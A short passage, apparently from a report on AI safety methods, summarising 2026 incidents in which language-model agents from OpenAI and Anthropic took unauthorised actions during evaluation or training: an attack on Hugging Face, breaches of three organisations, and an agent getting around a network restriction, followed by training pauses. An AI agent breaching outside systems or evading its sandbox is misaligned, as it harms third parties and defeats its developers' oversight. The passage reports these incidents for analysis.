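In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported unauthorised actions by language-model agents, which they train partly by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concerns a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents under evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped a training run in September after an agent got around a network restriction, and paused other tool-use training of its most capable models. OpenAI had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, as it explained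 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. None of these incidents tested the constrained methods, filters or learned models discussed above, so they provide no evidence about how often those methods fail.
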